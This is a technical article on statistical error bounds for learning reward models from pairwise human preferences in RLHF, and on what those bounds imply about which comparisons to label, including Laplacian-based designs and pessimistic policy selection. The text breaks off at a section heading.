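# Error bounds for learning rewards from pairwise preferences, and what they say about which comparisons to collect

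## Pairwise preferences, reward models and what an error bound says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgments of the models' responses. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a score, so that the preferred responses score higher. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. Each judgment counts as one comparison, or label.

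A language model can generate another dozen responses at little cost, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) points out. Labels are expensive, so a developer can produce far more pairs than anyone will pay to label and has to choose among them. Error bounds can inform that choice. An error bound limits how far the learned reward can be from the true one after n comparisons. If that limit depends on which pairs the annotators saw, it can help the developer choose pairs. Otherwise, a tighter bound may be a mathematical improvement without helping the developer decide which pairs to label.

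### Why annotators compare instead of scoring

PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, contains a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The annotator preferred the second reply. Few people would find that choice hard, but it is harder to give either reply a numerical score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), whose survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses this example throughout, add that comparing two candidates is often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch.

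Experiments support this, though with simpler material than chatbot replies. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker either to compare items or to give each item a number, then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which was larger. Direct comparisons had the lower error rate on six of the seven tasks, including judging the areas of circles (6% against 17%) and the pitch of piano notes (20% against 29%). The exception was judging advertising taglines (44% against 42%), which has no right answer, so "error" there means disagreement between workers. Comparing was also faster on all seven tasks, with median times 27% to 56% shorter.

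People's scores were noisier than their choices in the experiments, so a score may not be more informative than a comparison, even though two scores can be turned into a comparison but not the reverse. Shah and colleagues also proved that the estimation error shrinks in the same way with the number of judgments under both methods, up to constants, so which method is better depends mostly on the noise in a single judgment. When they estimated item qualities from five workers at a time, comparisons roughly halved the squared error for distances between cities (0.168 against 0.330) but made no real difference for counting spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350), where raw scores and comparisons had been about equally noisy.

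Whether to collect comparisons or ratings is still debated. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) report in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published findings favour comparisons, but they note that ratings take a single click and are far more abundant. In their simulations, a mix of both worked better than either alone when the order of the top items mattered most and the comparisons focused on those items. An intermediate option is to ask how much better the winner is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats answers such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" as ordered categories with their own probability model, because a binary label discards this information. Most of the theory, however, assumes binary labels.

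### From comparisons to a reward

The standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. Write r(x, y) for the true reward of response y to prompt x. The model assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap, which many papers call the margin. At a gap of 0, each response wins 50% of the time. At a gap of 2, the better response wins 88% of the time, and at 5 it wins 99.3%. Real preferences can deviate from this pattern, for instance when annotators want different things.

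Fitting the reward means choosing the function under which the observed choices are most probable, the maximum likelihood estimate. If yᵢ⁺ is the response that won the i-th comparison and yᵢ⁻ the one that lost, the estimate maximises the log-likelihood

ℓ(r) = Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ).

In practice, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network to raise ℓ. Theorists usually study a simpler version in which the network turns each prompt and response into a fixed list of d numbers, the features φ(x, y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ(x, y), which leaves only the weights θ to learn. The reward gap is then θ·(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)), and fitting θ is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Liu and colleagues give d as 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

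The likelihood depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x doesn't change these differences. Comparisons within prompts therefore identify the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, however much data is collected. A score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself, and 3.2 for a poem can't be compared with 1.1 for tax advice. Theorists fix the constant by convention, typically by requiring the scores to sum to zero.

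*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill, 2025) proves that no algorithm using ordinal comparisons alone can systematically recover the most preferred model, because "A beats B" does not reveal whether fixing a factual error on one prompt is worth more than better style on another. To supply this information, Whitfill collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for an improvement. The Bradley–Terry model can instead infer the size of the gap between two responses from how often annotators choose the lower-reward one, provided its logistic formula holds. How much the objection matters therefore depends on how far one trusts that formula.

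### How much one comparison is worth

Since upsets carry the information about size, pairs that never produce upsets carry little of it. The calculation is short. Let Δ be the gap of one pair, p = σ(Δ) the chance that the first response wins, and a the label, equal to 1 if it does and 0 if not. The log-likelihood of the label is

a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p).

The logistic function has derivative σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so the slope of this expression in Δ is a − p. At the true gap, the slope has mean zero and variance p(1 − p). This variance is the Fisher information, which we call label information for a single comparison. After m independent labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(m·p(1 − p)), which gives the last column below.

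| Reward gap | Chance the better response wins | Label information p(1 − p) | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 600 |

Comparisons that one response almost always wins provide little information about the size of the reward gap, because nearly all gaps above some point predict the same labels. Suppose someone collects 100 labels to tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 6. The expected number of wins for the lower-reward response is 0.7 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, and in both cases the most likely result is that it never wins. It is easier to tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 1, because the first response should win about 50 times with a gap of 0 and about 73 times with a gap of 1.

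When the gap is large, one label is usually enough to show which response is better. With a gap of 5, the label picks the better response 99.3% of the time. Whether a pair is worth labelling therefore depends on what the collector wants to know about it.

### The information matrix

One pair is rarely interesting in itself. What matters is how labels on some pairs pin down the weights θ, which then determine the gaps of all the others. Write zᵢ for the feature difference of the i-th pair. The information matrix averages the products of these differences with themselves:

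Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) use this version in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. A finer version multiplies each term by its label information pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so that one-sided pairs count for less. Computing it requires the true gaps, which are unknown at the start.

The matrix Σ defines a norm for measuring error. If v is the difference between the estimated and true weights, its length in this norm is √(vᵀΣv), which equals the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the collected pairs. An error in the weights therefore counts only to the extent that it changes the estimated reward gaps of those pairs.

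Suppose a reward model has two features, the length of a response and its accuracy, and the collector has labelled 100 pairs. In 90 of them the responses differ only by one unit of length, and in the other 10 only by one unit of accuracy. The squared error norm is then 0.9v₁² + 0.1v₂², where v₁ and v₂ are the errors in the weights on length and accuracy. The errors with a norm below 0.1 form an ellipse stretched along the accuracy axis, so the weight on length can be off by up to 0.105 and the weight on accuracy by up to 0.316. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix, here 0.1, measures the information in the direction the data cover worst, and it sets the length of the long axis. If no pair differed in accuracy, this eigenvalue would be zero and the ellipse would become an endless strip, so the error norm could be small however wrong the accuracy weight was. Zhu and colleagues give a case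 of this kind with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first entries cancel, so even repeated judgments of that pair give no information about the first weight.

Choosing pairs that split the same 100 labels evenly limits the error in each weight to at most 0.141 at the same error norm. With the 90–10 split, reaching that accuracy on the second weight would take five times as many labels.

An even split doesn't equalise the two errors when labels on the two kinds of pair carry different amounts of information. If length barely matters to the annotators, the length pairs are near-ties. If one unit of accuracy also makes a gap of 2, a label on an accuracy pair carries 0.105 instead of 0.25, and equalising the errors takes about 70% of the labels for the accuracy pairs. Someone who read the table above as advice to label near-ties would give most of the labels to the length pairs instead. Near-ties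 give more information per label only about the direction in which their features differ, which is of little use if that direction is already well covered or irrelevant.

### Reading a bound

Zhu and colleagues' result for the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is typical of the form such bounds take. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error norm of (θ̂ − θ) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ).

Authors often shorten this to "constant times √(d/n)", where d is the number of weights to learn and n is the number of comparisons. Collecting four times as many comparisons therefore halves the bound. With LLaMA's 4,096 features, √(d/n) is 0.64 at 10,000 comparisons and reaches 0.1 only at about 410,000. The failure probability δ, which allows for an unlucky batch of labels, barely affects the bound, since cutting it from 5% to 0.1% raises log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 6.9, a small change compared with 4,096.

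The constant deserves more suspicion. In the full statement it contains 1/γ, where γ = 1/(2 + eᴸᴮ + e⁻ᴸᴮ), L bounds the length of the feature vectors and B bounds the length of the weight vector. γ equals the label information p(1 − p) at a reward gap of LB, so the proof in effect treats every comparison as if it were very one-sided and therefore uninformative. When LB is 5, 1/γ is about 150, compared with 4 for tied pairs. It grows exponentially with the range of rewards, which is a serious problem for methods that collect comparisons while the model is in training.

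Some limit on the range is necessary, however. Shah and colleagues show that the worst-case error is infinite without one, since a response that wins every time might be ahead by 10 or by 1,000. The bounds also require that the Bradley–Terry formula holds with the assumed features and that the labels are independent given the pairs. In the simplest theorems, the collector must also fix the pairs before seeing any labels, so choosing new pairs based on earlier answers requires a different proof.

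The chosen pairs appear nowhere on the right-hand side of this bound. They sit inside the error norm on the left. A dataset that ignores accuracy altogether gets the same guarantee as a balanced one, because the measure of error ignores accuracy too. To compare two sets of pairs one has to hold the measure fixed, and the usual step is an inequality for the gap of any new pair with feature difference z:

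error in the gap ≤ (error norm) × √( zᵀΣ⁻¹z ).

The collected pairs affect the bound through the second factor. In the example with the 90–10 split, this factor is 1.05 for a new pair that differs in length and 3.16 for one that differs in accuracy. Many sampling designs (rules for which pairs to label and how often) in effect make this factor small for the pairs that matter.

These results are all upper bounds, meaning errors that a given method is guaranteed not to exceed. An upper bound alone cannot prove one set of pairs better than another. If the guarantee is 0.2 for one set and 0.4 for the other, the second set may still have the smaller actual error because its bound is looser. A lower bound, which is an error that no method can beat on every problem, rules out this possibility when it has the same form as the upper bound. For a fixed list of d items, Shah and colleagues proved upper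 and lower bounds on the squared error in the error norm that both scale as d/n. The bounds match up to constants, so no estimator can achieve a better rate.

Such pairs of bounds are usually worst-case, meaning they describe the hardest problem in a class. An instance-dependent bound adapts to the problem at hand. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticise earlier work on choosing comparisons for having only worst-case bounds.

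### Four things a bound can control

Two bounds with the same √(d/n) rate may apply to different quantities. Parameter error, the distance between estimated and true weights, is the easiest to analyse. It suits linear rewards but is less meaningful for a neural network, where different weights can compute the same scores.

Error in reward gaps avoids this because it depends only on the reward model's outputs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) bounds the average squared error of the gaps over pairs drawn from a test distribution, which need not resemble the pairs that annotators labelled. Shifting all of a prompt's rewards by the same constant does not change this error.

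The sign of the gap often matters more than its size. A reward model orders a pair correctly whenever its error on the gap is smaller than the gap itself, and Pukdee and colleagues use this fact to turn a bound on squared error into a bound on the share of pairs ordered correctly. Suppose the average squared error is 0.04 and 90% of test pairs have a true gap of at least 1. At most 4% of pairs can have an error of 1 or more, so at least 86% are ordered correctly. Smaller errors or larger true gaps improve the bound, but the collector has no direct control over the gaps. Zhao and Jun require the correct order for every pair in the pool with high probability, which is a stricter standard. Under it, a pair whose gap is between 1 and 5 needs no further labels because its sign is known, while a pair whose gap is between −0.2 and 0.3 does, even though the first interval is eight times as wide.

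The last target is the quality of the final policy. A policy is the rule that produces responses, here the language model itself: π(y | x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with y. Developers do not simply maximise the learned reward, because the model would drift towards odd responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. They maximise

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over prompts and the policy's own responses, and π₀ is the model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new response probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective multiplies each old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Small errors in the reward can therefore grow: with β = 0.1, an error of 0.2 in a gap changes the relative odds of the two responses by a factor of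 7.4.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts the same formula, which gives the best policy for a reward, to express the reward gap between two responses in terms of how much the policy has raised or lowered their probabilities. The unknown constant for each prompt cancels in the gap. DPO puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and fits the policy to the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model. This is still maximum likelihood estimation, so the same questions about information and choice of pairs arise.

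A reward model can order some responses wrongly and still produce a good policy. Zhao and Jun give the case of three responses where the model identifies the best one but swaps the other two, so a policy that always picks the top-scoring response loses nothing. Zhu and colleagues prove a more worrying result for a problem with four possible responses. The policy that picks the highest estimated reward falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has, even though the bound on parameter error keeps shrinking. That bound measures error on the collected pairs, but the policy can choose a response that those pairs hardly cover. They propose rating each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data, which makes the shortfall fall as 1/√n.

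Label information applies to the first two targets, and there is some evidence that it is a poor guide to the last. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* describes training runs on pairs sorted by reward gap, using a trusted reward model as a proxy for the true reward. Easier pairs, which have larger gaps and hence less label information, consistently gave better results than harder ones, especially for smaller models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

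## Scoring a fixed list of items: which items should be compared

Suppose a developer has ten answers to one prompt and wants a score for each. Without features that link the answers, each score is a separate unknown, and the ten answers form 45 possible pairs. Shah and colleagues worked out how the choice of pairs to compare affects the error in the fitted scores. Their results cover the Bradley–Terry model and similar models such as the Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal one.

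### Items as points, comparisons as edges

The comparison graph has a point for each of the d items and an edge between any two items that annotators compare, weighted by that pair's share of the n comparisons. The graph has to be connected, meaning that a path of edges runs between any two items. If it is in two separate pieces, raising every score in one piece by 3 changes none of the predicted labels, so we cannot learn from the data how items in one piece compare with items in the other.

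The graph Laplacian L stores the weights in a d × d matrix. The diagonal entry for an item is the share of comparisons that include it, and the entry for two different items is minus the share between those two. If items A, B and C form a chain, with half of the comparisons on A–B and half on B–C, the rows of L are (0.5, −0.5, 0), (−0.5, 1, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5). This is the information matrix Σ again, with feature differences that consist of one 1, one −1 and otherwise zeros. If v lists the errors in the estimated scores and sⱼₖ is the share of comparisons between items j and k, then

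vᵀLv = Σ sⱼₖ (vⱼ − vₖ)², summed over pairs.

The square root of this sum is the error norm from before, known for this matrix as the Laplacian norm.

### Bounds for two kinds of error

Shah and colleagues assume that the true scores sum to zero and lie between −B and B, that the collector fixes all pairs in advance, and that the fitting procedure searches only within the same range. The worst-case expected error in the squared Laplacian norm then satisfies

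c₁ · d/n ≤ E[vᵀLv] ≤ c₂ · d/n.

The upper bound holds for the maximum likelihood estimate. The lower bound holds for every estimator once n reaches a multiple of tr(L†)/B², where tr(L†) is the sum of the reciprocals of L's non-zero eigenvalues. Neither constant depends on the graph, so these bounds, like Zhu and colleagues', don't help in choosing which pairs to compare.

Ordinary squared error, the sum of vⱼ² over all items, does depend on the graph. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always zero, since adding a constant to every score changes no gap. Write λ₂ for the second smallest, which is positive if the graph is connected. In slightly simplified form, the result is

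c₃ · max(d², 1/λ₂)/n ≤ E[Σ vⱼ²] ≤ c₄ · d/(λ₂n).

The upper bound follows from the previous one because vᵀLv is at least λ₂ times Σ vⱼ² whenever the errors sum to zero. This makes λ₂ the smallest possible ratio of error on the compared pairs to total error. For general reward models, a similar ratio called connectivity is used in the same way.

As in Zhu and colleagues' bound, the constants depend on the score range. For the Bradley–Terry model, the upper bounds contain the factor ζ²/γ², where γ is the label information at the largest possible gap, 2B, and ζ = 0.25/γ. With B = 1, γ is 0.105 and ζ is 2.38, so the factor is about 510. (The paper prints 0.25 and 1.43, which do not follow from its definitions.) With B = 2, the factor is about 640,000. The lower bound in the Laplacian norm contains 1/ζ, which falls as the range widens. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree on how the error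 depends on d and n, but they give little information about how much a wide score range increases it.

### Why the eigenvalues decide the error

An eigenvector of L is a pattern of errors across the items, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly that pattern shows up in the compared pairs. Take a pattern u whose squared entries sum to 1, with eigenvalue λ, and suppose the estimate is off by t·u. The average squared error in the compared gaps is then λt². Near a tie, each label has label information 1/4, so n labels carry nλ/4 units of information about t. In large samples, the variance of t is the reciprocal, 4/(nλ). The errors in different patterns are uncorrelated, so the total squared error is

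(4/n) · (1/λ₂ + … + 1/λ_d) = 4·tr(L†)/n.

Each comparison involves two items, so the diagonal of L always sums to 2, and so do the eigenvalues. The choice of comparisons only affects how this total is divided among the d − 1 patterns. The sum of reciprocals is smallest when all the non-zero eigenvalues equal 2/(d − 1), which happens when every pair gets the same number of comparisons. Comparing all pairs equally often is therefore the best design for nearly tied items.

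### Ten items near a tie

If the scores of ten items sum to zero, their total squared error is the sum of the squared errors in all 45 pairwise gaps, divided by 10. The variances of the gaps are therefore enough to calculate the error.

In a chain, each of the nine links gets n/9 labels, so its estimated gap has variance 4/(n/9) = 36/n. Variances add along the chain, so the estimated gap between items k places apart has variance 36k/n. There are 10 − k such pairs, and k(10 − k) sums to 165 over k = 1 to 9. Summing the variances over all pairs and dividing by 10 gives a total of (165 × 36/n)/10 = 594/n.

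If one item, the hub, is compared with each of the others, the nine gaps between the hub and another item again have variance 36/n. Each of the other 36 gaps combines two hub gaps, so its variance is 72/n. The total is (9 × 36 + 36 × 72)/(10n), or about 292/n.

If the labels are split evenly across all 45 pairs, each pair gets n/45 labels, and a direct comparison alone would give a variance of 180/n. Each pair also has eight indirect routes through a third item, each with variance 360/n. Adding the information (inverse variance) from all nine routes gives n/180 + 8n/360 = n/36, so every gap has variance 36/n and the total is (45 × 36/n)/10 = 162/n.

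The table adds a fourth design, in which two groups of five compare all pairs internally and a single edge joins the groups.

| Design | λ₂ | tr(L†) | Total squared error | Variance of the least certain gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.222 | 40.5 | 162/n | 36/n |
| One hub | 0.111 | 72.9 | 292/n | 72/n |
| Two groups, one link | 0.014 | 102.9 | 412/n | 151/n |
| Chain | 0.011 | 148.5 | 594/n | 324/n |

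With 900 labels, the gap between the two ends of the chain has a standard error of 0.6, compared with 0.2 for any gap in the all-pairs design. About 62% of the chain's total error comes from one pattern, in which the scores are too high at one end and gradually become too low towards the other. Each neighbouring gap is then only slightly wrong, so the pattern is hard to detect from the labels.

Collectors should spread comparisons over all pairs and, where that is impossible, avoid long chains and bottlenecks. This matters more for longer lists. At 100 items, a chain needs about 34 times as many labels as the all-pairs design for the same total error, while a hub still needs only about twice as many. Shah and colleagues class the hub and all-pairs designs as equally good because both have errors of order d²/n and the theorem ignores constant factors, but the factor of two would matter to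 a developer paying for labels.

A list of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, too many to label even once each. Shah and colleagues recommend choosing pairs that form an expander, a sparse graph in which no large group of items is connected to the rest by only a few edges. If each item is compared with ten others, annotators see only 5,000 different pairs, and the error is still of order d²/n for d items and n comparisons.

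### Why no estimator can do much better

The proof of the lower bound uses Fano's method, a standard technique. It starts from a large collection of score vectors that lie far apart but predict almost the same labels. An estimator with a small error could identify which vector produced the data. If the labels contain too little information to identify the vector, no such estimator exists.

Shah and colleagues construct a collection of score vectors whose size grows exponentially with d, so identifying one vector takes an amount of information proportional to d. The information n labels give for telling w from w′ is at most a constant times n(w − w′)ᵀL(w − w′). If the squared Laplacian distances between the vectors are a small multiple of d/n, the labels cannot tell them apart, which gives the d/n bound. For ordinary squared error, part of the proof stretches the vectors along patterns with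 small eigenvalues, where large changes in the scores have little effect on the labels.

Suppose two score vectors for the ten-item chain differ by a slow tilt of length 0.5. After 900 labels on the chain, the data typically favour the true vector by odds of only 1.4 to 1, compared with about 500 to 1 if the labels are spread equally over all pairs.

### Tests of the rule and a tighter bound

In simulations with the Thurstone model, Shah and colleagues generated true scores in six ways, including some that are the hardest for the all-pairs and hub designs according to their proof. Those two designs still had the lowest errors, and the chain and the two-group design had the highest. They also ran experiments on Mechanical Turk in which workers judged circle areas, people's ages or distances between cities. Each task had 140 workers, and each worker was assigned to one of five designs. All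 pairs did best and the chain did worst, which broadly matches the theory. However, these tasks have correct answers, which comparisons of chatbot replies often lack.

The bounds do not settle how fast the error shrinks for every design. For a chain, the upper bound is of order d⁴/n and the lower bound d³/n. For a square grid, where each item is compared with at most four neighbours, they are d³/n and d²/n, so Shah and colleagues could not say whether a grid was among the best designs. They conjectured that the true error scales as tr(L†)/n, the quantity in the ten-item calculation. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, confirmed half of the conjecture, that the error is at least of this order.

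Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, obtained a tighter upper bound by treating each edge as a one-ohm resistor. Resistances add along a chain and fall with parallel routes, just as the variances do in the ten-item example. Their estimator fits scores to the logarithms of the win ratios by least squares. When each compared pair gets many labels, its error matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors and the effect of the score range. The same researchers determined the best possible rate for this case, up to a constant factor, in *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model*.

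The resistance bound shows that the grid is within logarithmic factors of optimal after all. The best design remains the same, but the collector can choose from more designs that are nearly as good.

These alternatives depend on the Bradley–Terry formula or something similar, because indirect comparisons help only if score gaps add up along a path. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) analyses models that assume much less about the win probabilities. Under these models, the worst-case error stays above a constant for many common graphs, even when a Bradley–Terry fit on the same graph would recover the right scores. A collector who doubts the formula therefore has more reason to compare the important pairs directly.

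### When no finite estimate exists

An item that wins every comparison has no finite maximum likelihood score, because raising its score always makes the data more probable. The same problem arises if a group of items never loses to the rest. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) builds on Zermelo and Ford's condition that a unique estimate exists if and only if, in every split of the items into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

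With ten tied items and 90 labels, a chain or hub violates this condition about 1.7% of the time, since every link needs a win in each direction. The all-pairs design, with two labels per pair, violates it less than 0.01% of the time. But if one item leads each of the other nine by 5, it wins all 18 of its comparisons 89% of the time, even in the all-pairs design. Shah and colleagues avoid infinite scores by capping them at B, but the collector must know B.

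The exact condition is also hard to use for planning because one can check it only after labelling. Bong and Rinaldo give a sufficient condition that depends on the design and the true scores. They multiply each edge weight in the Laplacian by the pair's label information, p(1 − p). If the second-smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is at least 2·log(d)/n, a finite estimate exists with probability at least 1 − 2/√d. This lower bound is 98% for 10,000 items but only 37% for ten, so the guarantee is mainly useful for long lists.

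### When scores are far apart

Bong and Rinaldo's error bound uses the same weighted matrix, but it doesn't require knowing B, and it depends on the gaps between compared items rather than the largest gap in the whole list. However, it needs a stronger condition on the eigenvalue and uses a more lenient measure of error, which grows quadratically for small errors but only linearly for large ones.

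In Bong and Rinaldo's main example, d items have scores spaced evenly between −B and B, and annotators compare each item only with those at most W places away. Shah and colleagues' bound contains the factor e^(4B), while the new bound contains e^(4BW/d). With B = 3 and W equal to a tenth of the list, the factor drops from about 163,000 to 3.3. In simulations with 100 items and five labels per compared pair, the new bound followed the measured error much more closely as B and W changed. Bong and Rinaldo shifted the curves to ignore unknown constants, so the comparison covers only how fast the errors grow.

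Here the tighter bound changes which comparisons to collect. With a fixed number of labels, the bound is proportional to (d/W)²·e^(4BW/d). It is large when the band is too narrow, because the comparisons connect the items poorly, and when the band is too wide, because some labels are uninformative. The bound is smallest when the most distant compared items are one unit of reward apart.

That distance is probably too cautious. If all the scores stretch by the same small percentage, a gap g changes in proportion to g, so one label carries g²·p(1 − p) units of information about the stretch. This information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better item wins 92% of the time. Comparing only immediate neighbours would waste labels on a long list, even though near-ties have the highest label information.

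Choosing such a band requires a rough ranking in advance. Bong and Rinaldo suggest that a collector could take it from the current estimates, but they leave the theory of that procedure open. Even with a known ranking, how the error depends on the score range κ remains unsettled. In *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021), the upper and lower bounds on the error in the worst-estimated item differ by a factor of e^(3κ) and a logarithmic factor, even on regular graphs.

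### Why a fixed list is not enough

All these designs assume that the same items appear in many comparisons. A language model writes new responses to each prompt, and most of them appear in only one comparison. A dataset with 10,000 prompts and two responses to each has a graph of 20,000 points in 10,000 separate pieces. Its λ₂ is zero and would stay zero with more labels on the same pairs. Comparing more responses per prompt would help to score those responses, but the reward model also has to score text that the language model has not yet written.

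Saha and Rajkumar (2018), in *Ranking with Features*, likewise point out that without features, a new item's position in a ranking is unknown until someone compares it with the others. They show that if the features of all m items are combinations of those of α independent items, the number of pairs needed can fall from order m·log m to order α·log α. A label on one pair then provides information about the scores of other items with related features, including items that no annotator has seen.

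## Rewards that are linear in known features: the standard bound and the designs built on it

Features let a reward model score responses that nobody has compared. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues proved the standard error bound for rewards of the form θ·φ(x, y) with known features φ. Later work on sampling designs has built on this bound or tightened it.

### The full bound

Write θ* for the true weights and v = θ̂ − θ* for the error of the maximum likelihood estimate. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

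√( vᵀ(Σ + λI)v ) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

As before, d is the number of weights, n the number of comparisons and Σ the information matrix without label information. C is a constant that is the same for every problem, I is the identity matrix, and B is an upper bound on the lengths of the true and estimated weight vectors.

The short version of the bound given earlier left out λ. If the pairs miss some direction, Σ has no inverse, and adding λ to every direction makes it invertible. This adds the term λB² to the bound, because only the cap B limits the error in a missed direction. Setting λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n) makes the two terms under the root equal, so the extra term increases the bound by a factor of only √2.

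The remaining symbol, γ, is a lower limit on the label information of any pair. Two feature vectors of length at most L can differ by a vector of length 2L, so a reward gap can reach 2LB. The lemma has LB in its formula for γ, but the proof uses 2LB, which is the right value:

γ = 1 / (2 + e²ᴸᴮ + e⁻²ᴸᴮ).

The correction matters when rewards vary widely. At LB = 5, 1/γ is about 22,000 instead of 150.

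### How the proof works

The proof compares how sharply the likelihood curves with how far random labels can push its peak. Let ℓ(θ) be the average negative log-likelihood, which the estimate minimises. Its matrix of second derivatives is

(1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ,

which is the information matrix weighted by label information. Since pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is at least γ for all allowed weights, the curvature is at least γΣ. The function therefore rises above its tangent at the truth by at least a quadratic amount:

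ℓ(θ* + v) ≥ ℓ(θ*) + ∇ℓ(θ*)·v + (γ/2)·vᵀΣv.

With unlimited data the slope ∇ℓ(θ*) would be zero. With n labels it equals −(1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ, where aᵢ is the label, 1 or 0. As before, aᵢ − pᵢ has mean zero and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/4. If we measure the slope in the norm of Σ⁻¹, its expected squared size is

(1/n²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢᵀΣ⁻¹zᵢ ≤ (1/4n²) Σᵢ zᵢᵀΣ⁻¹zᵢ = d/(4n).

The last step holds because the sum equals n times the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, which is nd. The bound depends on d because of this trace, which is the same for every choice of pairs. A standard inequality for sums of independent terms converts the bound on the average into one that holds with probability 1 − δ, and adds a log(1/δ) term.

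The estimate fits the labels at least as well as the truth does, so ℓ(θ* + v) ≤ ℓ(θ*). Combining this with the curvature inequality gives

(γ/2)·vᵀΣv ≤ −∇ℓ(θ*)·v ≤ (size of the slope) × √(vᵀΣv).

Dividing both sides by √(vᵀΣv) shows that the error norm is at most 2/γ times the size of the slope, which is the bound without λ.

This argument combines the smallest possible curvature, γ, with the largest possible noise, 1/4. At the true weights, both equal p(1 − p), so a label on a one-sided pair has little curvature but also little noise. Later proofs use this equality to replace 1/γ with its square root. For a largest reward gap of 5, the factor drops from 150 to about 12. This improves the guarantee but gives no new reason to label one pair over another, because γ depends on the allowed range of rewards and not on the chosen pairs.

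### When the highest estimated reward is the wrong choice

A small error norm does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt, four responses and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

All but one of the n labels compare A with B, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining label compares B with C and provides the only information about the first feature. C is better, but B has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If B wins, the estimated first weight is positive, and A or B gets the highest estimated reward. A greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest estimate, then loses at least 1 compared with D. For large n the expected loss is about 0.27, well above the 0.1 in the theorem.

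The pessimistic method instead scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any weight vector within the error bound gives it. If u is the policy's average feature vector and f the right-hand side of the bound, this score is

u·θ̂ − f · √( uᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u ).

The second term is a penalty for features that the data cover poorly. In the example, C always scores 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set of plausible weights contains the true ones, in which case A and B score no higher than their true rewards of −0.9 and −1. The pessimistic policy then picks C or D and loses at most 0.1. Once n is large enough, D's penalty is below 0.1 and the policy loses nothing.

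The general guarantee follows from the same reasoning. A policy's pessimistic score is at most its true value, so the chosen policy's true value is at least the best policy's pessimistic score, and the shortfall is at most twice the best policy's penalty. The data have to cover the features of good responses, but not every response a policy might produce. Zhu and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same order, so no other method can do better by more than a constant factor on every problem with a given level of coverage.

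Only differences between features matter for choosing a response, so we can subtract the same reference vector from every feature vector before computing the penalty. Otherwise, the penalty can be very large for a feature that all responses share and that no comparison could measure. Zhu and colleagues suggest subtracting the most common feature vector in the data.

The penalty is impractical to compute exactly for a neural network, and their error bound for neural networks also has a term that does not shrink with n. They argue that the usual penalty for moving away from the initial model has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

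A collector who can choose the pairs has the simpler option of comparing B with C directly. With 50 labels on that pair, B would win at least half of them less than 0.1% of the time, so the greedy policy would almost never make this mistake.

### From the bound to a sampling design

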